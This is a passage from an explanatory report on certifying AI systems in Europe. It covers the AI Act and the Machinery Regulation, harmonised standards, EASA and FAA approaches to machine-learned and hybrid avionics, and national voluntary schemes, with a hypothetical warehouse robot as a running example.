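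Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law can assess AI for a transitional period if authorities have checked certain competences, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amended Act lists codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and knowledge-based systems, and another covers machine learning on images and video. Hybrids have no separate code, so the lift manufacturer should look for a body with both codes and ask who there would test the connection between the network and the engine.

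### The robot and the Machinery Regulation

The robot falls under the Machinery Regulation, the EU law on machine safety. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved this law from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, because applying both laws in full could lead to overlaps. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section B. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

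The Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements have to apply by 2 August 2028. The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, but that depends on how closely the Commission follows the original requirements.

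The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and includes rules on machine learning. A notified body must assess embedded systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This assessment doesn't cover the rest of the machine.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers the robot's network, which stays fixed after release. Read literally, the term describes a system that changes its own behaviour during use. A broader reading includes any behaviour that came from training instead of from a programmer.

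The choice of reading affects the maker's duties and whether the network is high-risk under the AI Act, but not how often the network fails to detect people. On the broad reading, a notified body has to assess the network's safety function, and the network is high-risk. On the narrow reading, the maker may be able to assess the whole robot without a notified body. If so, no law requires a third-party assessment, and the network is therefore not high-risk.

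Both readings are defensible. A fixed network is less risky than one that keeps learning, because its test results stay valid until someone changes the network or its surroundings. But nobody specified its behaviour, so an outside check is useful even if that behaviour never changes. The maker would be wise to plan for the broad reading and consult a notified body before finishing the design.

The classification also depends on how a company sells the network. The regulation has another category for devices that detect people and are sold separately as safety components. Their manufacturers can do without a notified body only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission's draft guidelines also treat AI in this category as high-risk. A supplier that sold the robot's camera and network as a separate safety device could therefore have a high-risk product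 even on the narrow reading of "self-evolving".

### The technical file and later changes

Under the AI Act, the provider must prepare technical documentation before selling a high-risk system and keep it for ten years. The documentation describes the system's purpose, design, data, risk management and tests, and includes dated and signed test reports. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that the documents are harder to compile after development has finished. The robot's maker could reuse much of its safety case for the file that the Machinery Regulation requires.

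A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the AI Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

Lowering the robot's stopping threshold from 1.6 to 1.5 metres at full speed would probably meet this definition, because the evidence about the network would no longer support the safety claim. The maker could avoid a new assessment by having the original one cover several combinations of threshold and speed, including 1.5 metres at 1.42 metres per second.

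But the Machinery Regulation has its own, narrower definition. A change to a machine already on the market counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and also requires new guards or protective devices, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A customer who lowers the threshold increases a risk but might not need a new guard. The Commission does not have to carry over the AI Act's rule on reassessment, so this gap could remain.

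If a notified body has approved the robot's design, the maker has less freedom than the customer, because it has to tell that body about changes that could affect conformity and may need further approval for them. The maker should also lock the threshold so that customers can't change it.

### Which standards are ready

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards for high-risk AI at the Commission's request. By early December 2026, only the one on quality management had been cited in the Official Journal:

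| Subject | Stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Draft released for public comment by May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Draft released for public comment by May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | No draft released for public comment by May 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | No draft released for public comment by May 2026 |

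The date for EN 18286 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the stages in May come from Data Protection Report.

EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers, as the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* explains. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers how a company works, not how its product performs, so it gives no presumption of conformity with the robustness requirements in Article 15.

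Where a Section A law lets manufacturers opt out of assessment by an outside body, that option depends on standards for all the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15. EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is outside that range. If the duties applied today, no manufacturer of high-risk AI could use the option on the basis of harmonised standards. The missing standards must be ready by August 2028, or the Commission will have to issue common specifications.

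Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, the robot's maker can follow those for the AI Act, and its machine will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Regulation. The maker can also comply without a standard, but must then justify its own methods and limits.

### Was the delay justified?

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems. The European Parliament and Council postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively because standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. They argued that keeping the original dates would raise costs considerably and that companies needed time to adapt. Without shared methods, two assessors could reach different verdicts on the same product, as the laboratories that tested Llama 3.1 might have done.

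On the other hand, harmonised standards are voluntary, and a provider can test a system without one. During the extra 16 months, employers can use hiring systems that nobody has had to assess under the Act. A provider that sells at least one unit of a design before the duties apply can keep selling that design without meeting them, as long as it makes no significant change. A lift manufacturer could therefore release a new door controller in July 2028 and sell it for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

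The case for delay is strongest for the robustness requirement, because laboratories still lack a common way to measure robustness. The case is much weaker for logs, documentation and risk analysis, which providers can prepare without a new measurement method. Legislators could have postponed only the robustness requirement and kept the earlier dates for the others.

### Who should write the standards?

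The Act leaves terms such as "appropriate" robustness open, so those who write the standards strongly influence what the law requires in practice. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of standard-setting. It argued that private bodies were writing rules with far-reaching effects through a process that was not transparent, inclusive or accountable enough. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* reports that the group also considered the mix of interests unbalanced.

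The complaint about transparency has some support. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that confidentiality rules apply to all ongoing projects. Even the public draft on cybersecurity is for sale in catalogues such as iTeh Standards (*prEN 18282*, 2026), so outsiders may have to pay to read it.

Groups outside industry are also involved. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The Commission reviews a standard before citing it.

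The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that the inquiry ended in a finding of no maladministration on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of finished standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press for more transparency and suggested how. The Ombudsman's website lists the Commission's reply under 27 November.

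The decision concerns how the Commission did its job and does not establish whether consumers and workers have enough influence on the technical details of standards. For example, a committee on robustness might have to decide whether tests of person detection must include low sun. Robot makers know the most about this problem, but a maker whose network fails in low sun would benefit from leaving that condition out of the tests. Publishing the drafts and the reasons for such choices would let outsiders notice the omission before the standard takes effect.

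## Aviation certification of machine-learned, symbolic and hybrid AI

Aircraft, like machinery, come under Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, so the Act's requirements will apply to their manufacturers through aviation law. EASA is drafting the rules. Aviation authorities have certified safety-critical software for decades, but their usual method assumes that people specified what each part of a program does.

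### Why the usual method does not fit a trained network

For conventional airborne software, EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accept the standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. Engineers write requirements, refine them until a programmer can code from them, and trace each line of code back to a requirement. They test the code against the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches, such as a forgotten debugging function, may have no corresponding requirement, so the engineers must justify or remove it.

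The development assurance level determines how much of this they must do. Levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. DO-178C requires the strictest structural coverage at level A, weaker forms at B and C, and none at D.

The warehouse robot's stopping rule would suit this method because its one condition traces directly to the requirement to stop at 1.6 metres, but no single weight in the robot's neural network traces to the requirement to find people. Structural coverage doesn't help with the network either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because the same multiplications and additions run for every image.

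DO-178C still works for the program that runs the network. Engineers can use it to show that the program correctly multiplies its inputs by the approved weights, but they need other evidence that these are the right weights.

### What learning assurance adds

Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work that establishes, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The finished model must meet its requirements, handle new inputs and withstand disturbances. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W. EASA and the company Daedalean developed the W in two joint projects, according to a study on AVweb.

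Engineers must first define the network's operating domain and show that their data are accurate, complete and representative of it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes to check the density of the data and the stability of the model. Five conditions, such as altitude and visibility, with ten ranges each would produce 100,000 boxes, and ten conditions would produce 10 billion. Many combinations, such as snow at 30 degrees, can't occur, but engineers have to justify leaving them out.

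During training, developers record the data, settings and software so they can trace how they produced each version of the model. If they want credit for the training process, they also have to qualify the training tools by showing that they are reliable enough for this use. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the fixed model that will fly.

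Model verification uses independent data. EASA also asks for a quantified generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. Theory can supply one from the training data alone. If developers choose among N possible networks using n independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each, about the size of the collision-avoidance networks in the verification competition, has 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Even with a million training examples, the bound on its error rate on new data, at 95% confidence, is 38 percentage points above the training error. Researchers have derived tighter bounds, but testing the trained network on new data is usually more informative, because the number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network.

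The last step is to check the model after implementation. Developers train the network on powerful computers, then convert it to run on a smaller computer on the aircraft, perhaps with fewer digits per weight. They have to show that the conversion has not degraded the network's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to compare the models after integration, because they can't check this by examining the software or hardware separately. A later change of processor requires an impact analysis, and the old approval does not automatically carry over.

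EASA will not at first accept learned components at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance methods. Testing alone could not make up for this. Under aviation rules, catastrophic failures should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and showing this statistically would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

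### Symbolic and hybrid AI in EASA's proposed guidance

Until binding rules exist, EASA uses concept papers to tell applicants what it expects. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers only machine learning, but EASA noted in it that aviation's high safety standards were pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based AI. This suggests that developers see symbolic methods as easier to certify, although it doesn't show that they are right.

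On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its AI guidance, which adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning. It also extends the guidance from systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them under their oversight (Level 2) to advanced automation with little or no human involvement (Level 3).

EASA's definition of hybrid AI is narrower in one respect than the everyday meaning. EASA's slides define a hybrid as a mix of machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, or statistical methods such as Bayesian estimation. Hand-coded rules are ordinary software, so the warehouse robot would probably not count as a hybrid. Engineers would apply learning assurance to its network and DO-178C to its stopping rule. A system in which a network reports vehicles to the airport reasoning engine would be a hybrid, because the engine infers which runways are closed.

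For such engines, Issue 03 introduces an equivalent of learning assurance. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, developers have to show that the knowledge base is correct, complete and representative, much as they would for training data. If the airport's knowledge base lists fuel trucks as vehicles but not snowploughs, the engine might leave a runway open while a snowplough is on it. To find such omissions, experts would have to compare the knowledge base with the vehicles that use the airport.

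The essay, which covers the foreword and introduction of Issue 03, describes assurance for learned models and for knowledge bases, but no separate kind for their combination. Issue 03 allows an "AI constituent" to contain several components and treats the constituent from the outside as one ordinary part. An applicant could therefore set requirements for the network and engine together and test them at the constituent's boundary. The applicant would still need an interface contract between the two, for example to state what the engine should do when the network reports a vehicle with only 60% confidence.

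A rule-based monitor could make an aircraft safer without making the network it guards easier to certify. Aviation engineers can sometimes assign a component a lower assurance level when an independent component guards against its failures. But according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's position is that a learned component gets no reduction simply for being part of a larger system. If EASA applies this to a network behind a rule-based monitor, the monitor would not reduce the evidence the network needs.

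Issue 03 proposes a different reason for a reduction. If an applicant can demonstrate that the AI makes operations safer overall, an EASA board may lower the required level by one step. The reduction is not available for the most catastrophic failures.

Comments on Issue 03 were due by 12 August. EASA (2026) still called it "proposed" in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. Even the final version will be guidance rather than law.

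### The narrower scope of NPA 2025-07

EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and is limited to supervised and unsupervised machine learning. Unmanned Airspace reports that EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI.

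The developer of an airport reasoning engine has draft guidance to work from, but no proposed rule covers the engine. Leaving hybrids until later lets EASA learn from machine-learning applications first. But if the rules for neural networks are fixed before those for reasoning engines are worked out, a hybrid could end up with separate evidence for each part and no clear requirement for the connection between them.

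The general specifications also have to fit many areas of aviation. The project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, from aircraft design to ground handling. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the specifications to these areas, but *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that it was still to come. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

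Meanwhile, applicants can use project-specific agreements. EASA can set special conditions for a product and record in a certification review item how the applicant will meet them, using the concept papers as a basis.

### The joint standard ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators usually leave the engineering details to industry standards. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, a US-based standards body, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, uses a W-shaped process, as EASA's guidance does, and covers a learned component from its data requirements to its integration into the aircraft. DO-178C and its hardware equivalent still apply to the implementation.

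The first edition of the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe guidelines for systems "Implemented with Machine Learning", so a developer can't expect much help with a reasoning engine. EUROCAE also plans a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

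The standard is also late. The draft was open for comment from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and the committee then aimed to publish it in June 2026. That month, workshop slides by ELISA (2026), a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the new target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed it among standards under development. The delay also affects the law, because EASA wanted the standard ready in time to support its new rules.

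### How the FAA's approach differs

EASA wants general guidance before it approves many products. The FAA prefers to start with individual applications and develop broader standards from what it learns. Under its 2024 roadmap, applicants use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate. The FAA settles any new question in an issue paper, which records how a particular project will show compliance. The agency wants to begin with less critical functions and with networks that stay fixed after release.

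The two agencies also emphasise different evidence. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model instead of on how the deployed model performs. It has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements. For the warehouse robot's network, these might be:

| Characteristic | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Precision on the modelling data | Estimates differ from the recorded distances by at most 0.1 metres on average |
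| Behaviour inside and outside the operating domain | The network returns "cannot tell" when the light is below 100 lux |
| Expected error in use | It misses the person or overestimates by more than 0.2 metres in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters |
| Level of confidence | The test supports that error rate with 95% confidence |
| Sensitivity to changed inputs | Blur of 6 pixels raises the estimate by at most 0.1 metres |
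| Completeness of the data | The recordings cover every permitted combination of lighting and clothing |

The FAA has a point, because a careful process can still produce a poor network. But tests of the finished network can mislead if the test images were also used in training, and detecting this requires development records. At level D, good tests may provide most of the evidence. No feasible test is large enough to measure the rates of rarer, more serious failures, so the development process matters more for those.

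EASA's and the FAA's approaches may be compatible. A study by the FAA and Daedalean, available on AVweb, used a landing-guidance network to examine whether EASA's learning assurance could satisfy the intent of the FAA's processes. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues tried another method, Overarching Properties, on an AI system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. These properties require that the specified behaviour is what people need, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. They could suit a hybrid system because they apply equally to networks and rules. Both projects were research and did not certify a product.

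Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that without a common process, manufacturers would have to certify the same system twice, which could make machine learning too expensive. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all benefit from a single process. Even so, getting two approvals based on different evidence would cost more without necessarily making the system safer.

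### A neural network that recommends cruise altitudes

Collins Aerospace chose a modest function, Recommended Cruise Level, for its first application to the FAA. The function suggests the best altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing power, so Collins replaced it with a small neural network. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot, who makes the decision.

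Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and procedure, along with test results on accuracy and reliability. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. The network was a small part of a larger system, but this did not reduce the usual assurance requirements it had to meet.

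The case is good evidence that a regulator can accept a neural network under existing procedures, but weaker evidence about harder applications. DO-178C doesn't require structural coverage at level D, so Collins did not have to solve one of the main problems that networks create at higher levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, don't report the network's error rate or the number of tests, so outsiders can't judge how strict the criteria were.

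This network is unusually easy to test because the original algorithm can supply the correct answer for any input. If one comparison takes a second, a computer can make 3 million in about 35 days. If the testers draw inputs from the distribution that occurs in flight and find no unacceptable errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is at most 1 in a million. Engineers can't test the warehouse robot's network this way, because no algorithm can supply the true distance from an image.

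The approval in the issue paper covered a method of showing compliance, not the equipment itself. It did not cover a network that flies the aircraft, interprets camera images or keeps learning. The documented safeguard is the pilot rather than a rule that limits the network's output.

Engineers could, for example, take a network that recommends altitudes and add a rule, certified under DO-178C, that rejects any altitude above the maximum for the aircraft's current weight. If the maximum were 37,000 feet, the rule would block a recommendation of 39,000. It would not block 33,000 feet when 36,000 would burn less fuel, but that mistake only wastes fuel. The protection also depends on the rule receiving the correct weight. If the crew entered a weight 10 tonnes too low, the network could recommend an altitude too high for the aircraft and the rule could accept it.

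## National certification schemes compared with the EU route

Research institutes, authorities and testing companies in several European countries have created voluntary schemes for assessing AI, most of them before the AI Act became law. Some lead to a certificate, others to a report or a list of recommendations. None replaces the assessment that EU law requires for a high-risk system, but a manufacturer can use them to find faults, prepare documents or reassure customers.

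### Germany

The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS) published its assessment catalogue in 2021 and the English edition, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, in 2023. An assessor first describes the application and its boundaries, then rates the possible harm in six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each area that needs closer examination, the developers analyse the risks, set criteria and document their measures. The assessor then decides whether the measures meet the criteria and whether improvements in one area have caused problems in another.

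*Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) points out that the catalogue covers the ordinary software around an AI model as well as the model itself. An assessor could therefore include the warehouse robot's stopping rule. Fraunhofer IAIS (2025) calls the catalogue a kind of gold standard in Germany and reports that many companies use it. That is the publisher's own judgement, but researchers elsewhere also use the catalogue. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), for example, includes it in a framework for controlling bias in job-matching software.

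Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wrote a narrower set of criteria, called AIC4, for cloud services that use machine learning. An independent auditor examines the provider's controls, either on a particular date or over a past period, and writes a report for customers.

The newest national standard comes from MISSION KI, a government-funded project that acatech ran from May 2023 to December 2025. OECD's *MISSION KI* describes the standard as a voluntary self-assessment for AI below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. It draws on the Fraunhofer catalogue, AIC4 and VDE's *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, a specification that could form the basis for a trust label.

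A company using the standard first decides how much protection its application needs in areas such as reliability and transparency. It then breaks each area down into criteria, indicators and finally observables, which an assessor can check. It grades each observable from A to D and combines the grades. If the need for protection is high, the combined grade must be an A. The result covers only the assessed version and lapses if the purpose, the surroundings or the system changes significantly.

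The robot's maker could use this standard for the network that predicts which shelf staff will need next. Under the narrow reading of "self-evolving" in the Machinery Regulation, the network that detects people might not be high-risk either, so the standard could cover it too. But the standard does not quantify the remaining risk, so a buyer could not tell from an A whether the network misses 1 person in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

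The standard was in use in 2026. VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) offers workshops and an assessment that ends in a report. VDE's consultants advise the customer throughout and help document the results, so this is assisted self-assessment rather than independent certification. Companies that want a mark can go to the AI Quality & Testing Hub, which, according to VDE, audits AI independently and awards a seal. TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), the public requirements for a "tested AI application" mark, requires monitoring of "relevant" aspects of performance and requires the company to keep logs for an "appropriate" period. An assessor has to decide what those words mean for each product.

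The standardisation roadmap by the German standards bodies DIN and DKE identifies needs for action but does not certify anything. According to DIN, more than 570 experts helped to write the second edition, which lists 122 such needs. One was to develop criteria for the tools that test AI, and in February DIN (2026) published a specification for these tools, DIN SPEC 92006. Such criteria could prevent some disagreements like those that arose when three government institutes tested the same language model with different programs.

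### Austria, Switzerland and France

TÜV Austria issues certificates for systems that use machine learning. Its audit catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements cover a system from task definition to operation and include the statistical test on independent samples. The security requirements are only a baseline, and systems with significant security risks need a separate certificate. Schweighofer and colleagues explain that the certificate is not part of an accredited scheme or of the assessment that the AI Act requires, but they expect the method to meet the coming standards.

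Austria also has a newer seal. The *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline*, published by the research centre Know Center in September 2026, sets the conditions for awarding it. The guideline adds digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own data and technology, to the usual principles of trustworthy AI.

In Switzerland, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX developed a scheme from 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes a version with 139 objectives and 260 means of compliance (procedures, documents or technical methods that show an applicant has met an objective). Only 2 of the objectives cover safety, compared with 62 for human oversight, so the robot's maker would still rely mainly on machine-safety standards. The paper reports tests of the scheme on two applications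 but no certificates issued to customers.

The French national laboratory LNE certifies the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its certificate does not show how well the robot's network finds people. Confiance.ai, the French research programme behind the image-fault tests described earlier, developed methods and tools instead of certificates. The robot's maker could use the programme's tests for blur and missing pixels as evidence in any scheme that accepts them.

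### The schemes side by side

| Question | Fraunhofer catalogue | AIC4 | MISSION KI | TÜV Austria | ZHAW–CertX | LNE | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory for high-risk AI |
| What is assessed | Whole AI application | AI cloud service | One version of a lower-risk system | Machine-learning system | AI system throughout its life | Development and maintenance processes | AI system, or a product containing it |
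| Who assesses | Developer or outside assessor | Independent auditor | Company; outside check optional | TÜV Austria | CertX | LNE | Provider or notified body |
| Tests | Chosen to suit the risks | Checks of the provider's controls | Evidence and technical tests for each observable | Statistical test on independent samples | Methods matched to each objective | Audit of procedures | Tests against limits set in advance |
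| Numerical thresholds | Set for each application | Set for each service | Grades, no general failure rate | Derived from each system's risks | Applicant defines expected performance | None for the product | None in the law |
| Rule-based components | Included if inside the chosen boundary | Only as part of the service | Described with the system's other components | Checked as software and fallbacks | Considered as part of the whole system | Only through the company's procedures | Reasoning engines covered; simple rules only within a larger AI system |
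| Duration | No certificate | A date or past period | Until a significant change | Conditions apply after certification | Tests repeated after changes | Depends on continued compliance | Notified body's certificate lasts at most 4 or 5 years |
| Recognition abroad | No certificate to recognise | No automatic recognition | No automatic recognition | No automatic recognition | No automatic recognition | No automatic recognition | Valid throughout the EU |

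For a buyer, the most important difference is what each scheme assesses. LNE's certificate covers the maker's procedures, so it could remain valid even if a robot's maker released a new network every month. A MISSION KI result would lapse after a significant change to the network. LNE's approach is more convenient for the maker, but MISSION KI's gives the buyer more information about the product.

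No scheme in the table has a general limit on how often a system may fail. TÜV Austria's risk-based statistical test comes closest to a testable requirement. In the Swiss scheme, the applicant must define the expected performance and justify the measure, so how strict the assessment is depends largely on how the certifier judges that justification.

Rules receive less attention than networks. The Swiss scheme suggests listing the rules that led to a decision, such as the branches a decision tree followed. Such a list would help explain one decision but would not reveal that the robot's stopping and exit rules conflict. A maker of a hybrid system should therefore bring its own conflict checks and proofs to any of these assessments and ask the assessor to examine them.

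### What trials of the schemes found

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, tried the Fraunhofer catalogue on RIOT, an art installation that shows a film. A webcam takes a picture of the viewer's face, and a small neural network with 15,640 adjustable weights classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise. The film then continues differently for each emotion.

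Autischer and colleagues rated the possible harm as medium in four of the six areas and low in transparency and in safety and security. They then examined reliability and fairness in detail, and the system passed neither. It worked well enough for its purpose, but the developers had not tested its robustness or documented it completely. Autischer and colleagues thought better tests and documentation could correct the reliability problems. Fairness needed much more work, because the developers had not defined which groups to compare or how to measure differences between them.

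The catalogue gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* identifies one likely reason. The catalogue spreads its measures for data over all six areas, so a developer who wants to check only the data still has to consult every one.

RIOT was also an unusually difficult case because nobody maintained the software any more. The researchers had to assume which network the installation used, whereas an assessor working for a paying customer could have asked. The missing information was still a finding, because nobody can certify a particular version of a system without knowing which version is running.

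Autischer and colleagues drew the boundary of the AI application around the step from image to emotion, leaving out the logic that chooses the next scene. This does little harm in an art installation, but if an assessor drew the same boundary for the warehouse robot, the network could pass without anyone examining the stopping rule. A catalogue that covers surrounding software protects a hybrid system only if the assessor includes that software in the assessment.

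In *A Certification Scheme for Artificial Intelligence based Systems*, Swiss researchers Billeter, Brunner and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case in which a network detects vehicles on construction sites. They combined three public collections into 12,963 images showing seven types of vehicle. They used 85% for training, 10% for evaluation during development and 5% for the final test, with the same mix of vehicles in each part.

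This way of dividing data is common, but it leaves few examples of rare vehicles in the final test. The collection has 456 labelled mobile cranes, so about 23 are in the test set. Even if the network found all 23, a certifier could conclude only that it misses at most 12% of mobile cranes, at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker if several of the cranes appear in the same image. The certifier would have to decide whether to accept this evidence or require more images.

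Choosing a measure also takes judgement. One measure in the trial, intersection over union, divides the overlap between the predicted and true boxes around an object by the total area the two boxes cover. A perfect match scores 1. A box that fits a person exactly but leaves out the bottom tenth gets a high score of 0.9, but the warehouse robot could still hit the person's feet.

Forster and colleagues later automated much of the Swiss assessment. Their program retrains the model and repeats the tests whenever developers change the code or data. The researchers chose 50 of 95 technical methods for practical trials and tried the workflow on images of skin lesions and construction vehicles. They conclude that the scheme works in different settings, but they do not report how many faults it found or how long an assessment took. They also found fairness and human oversight hard to automate because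 both lack accepted measures. For example, a program can count how often the robot stops, but a person has to judge whether a supervisor understands its warnings.

TÜV Austria's findings come from audits of products already in use. Besides data leakage and poorly defined operating domains, Schweighofer and colleagues describe test sets that were too small to support the claimed performance. Some developers had used machine learning where a simple rule-based system could have worked. Others had not tested their input checks separately or recorded when a fallback took over. Without such records, the robot's maker could not tell when the scanner had stopped the robot after the network missed someone, and so could not check whether the network was getting worse.

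The MISSION KI project tried its test methods in medicine and health care. *TrustifAI*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), lists skin cancer detection, risks before intubation, tumour treatment, ambulance planning and therapist training, but gives no results. Some of these uses could be high-risk under the AI Act, whereas the project's finished standard covers systems below that level. Successful trials would support the test methods but would not extend the standard to high-risk products.

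Another German project tested how well companies could apply the law. *KI rechtssicher in die Praxis bringen* (2026), from the manufacturing research institute Fraunhofer IPA, reports on 15 AI applications from companies in Baden-Württemberg, in fields including manufacturing and humanoid robotics. A law firm determined the risk class of each application, then Fraunhofer IPA engineers examined the technical documents.

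Even companies with advanced AI development needed help. The risk class sometimes remained unclear, and it depended so much on details that a similar case was not always a reliable guide. Many experts wanted the regulation's term "self-evolving behaviour" clarified, which could determine whether the warehouse robot needs a notified body. Companies that built on someone else's general-purpose model had trouble getting the evidence they needed, and small development teams struggled with the workload. The project gave these companies useful advice, but its conclusions do not bind a notified body.

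### What the robot's maker could reuse

When a product must meet a second set of rules, its manufacturer can reuse documents more easily than test results. In 2025 Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) and two partners simulated a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. They examined the case of a manufacturer adding AI to a medical device that already complies with EU law. The agency's *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025) concludes that the manufacturer can extend its existing technical file, quality management, risk management and monitoring after sale. It can also reuse some of its security measures. For accuracy and robustness, however, the agency found no overlap between medical device law and the AI Act, so the manufacturer needs additional tests designed for AI.

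The same division probably applies to the robot, although it falls under a different product law:

| Evidence | Where the maker could reuse it | What it may have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Description, operating domain and hazard analysis | Every scheme that assesses a system | Rearrange it to fit each scheme |
| Rule proofs and braking measurements | Fraunhofer assessment and machinery file | Repeat them if the rules or brakes change |
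| Test of the network in 2,995 encounters | Any scheme that accepts the sampling method | Test new encounters if the network has changed or the assessor requires a fresh sample |
| Development and monitoring procedures | LNE audit and EU quality management | Fill the gaps between the two sets of requirements |
| MISSION KI grades | Conversations with customers | Measure failure rates for a safety claim |

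The network test takes about 100 hours, so the maker would need 200 if TÜV Austria and a notified body each demanded their own sample. The maker could avoid the second test by asking both to approve the sampling plan beforehand and having an accredited laboratory carry it out. Both assessors could then use the same results, as long as the maker did not retrain the network in between.

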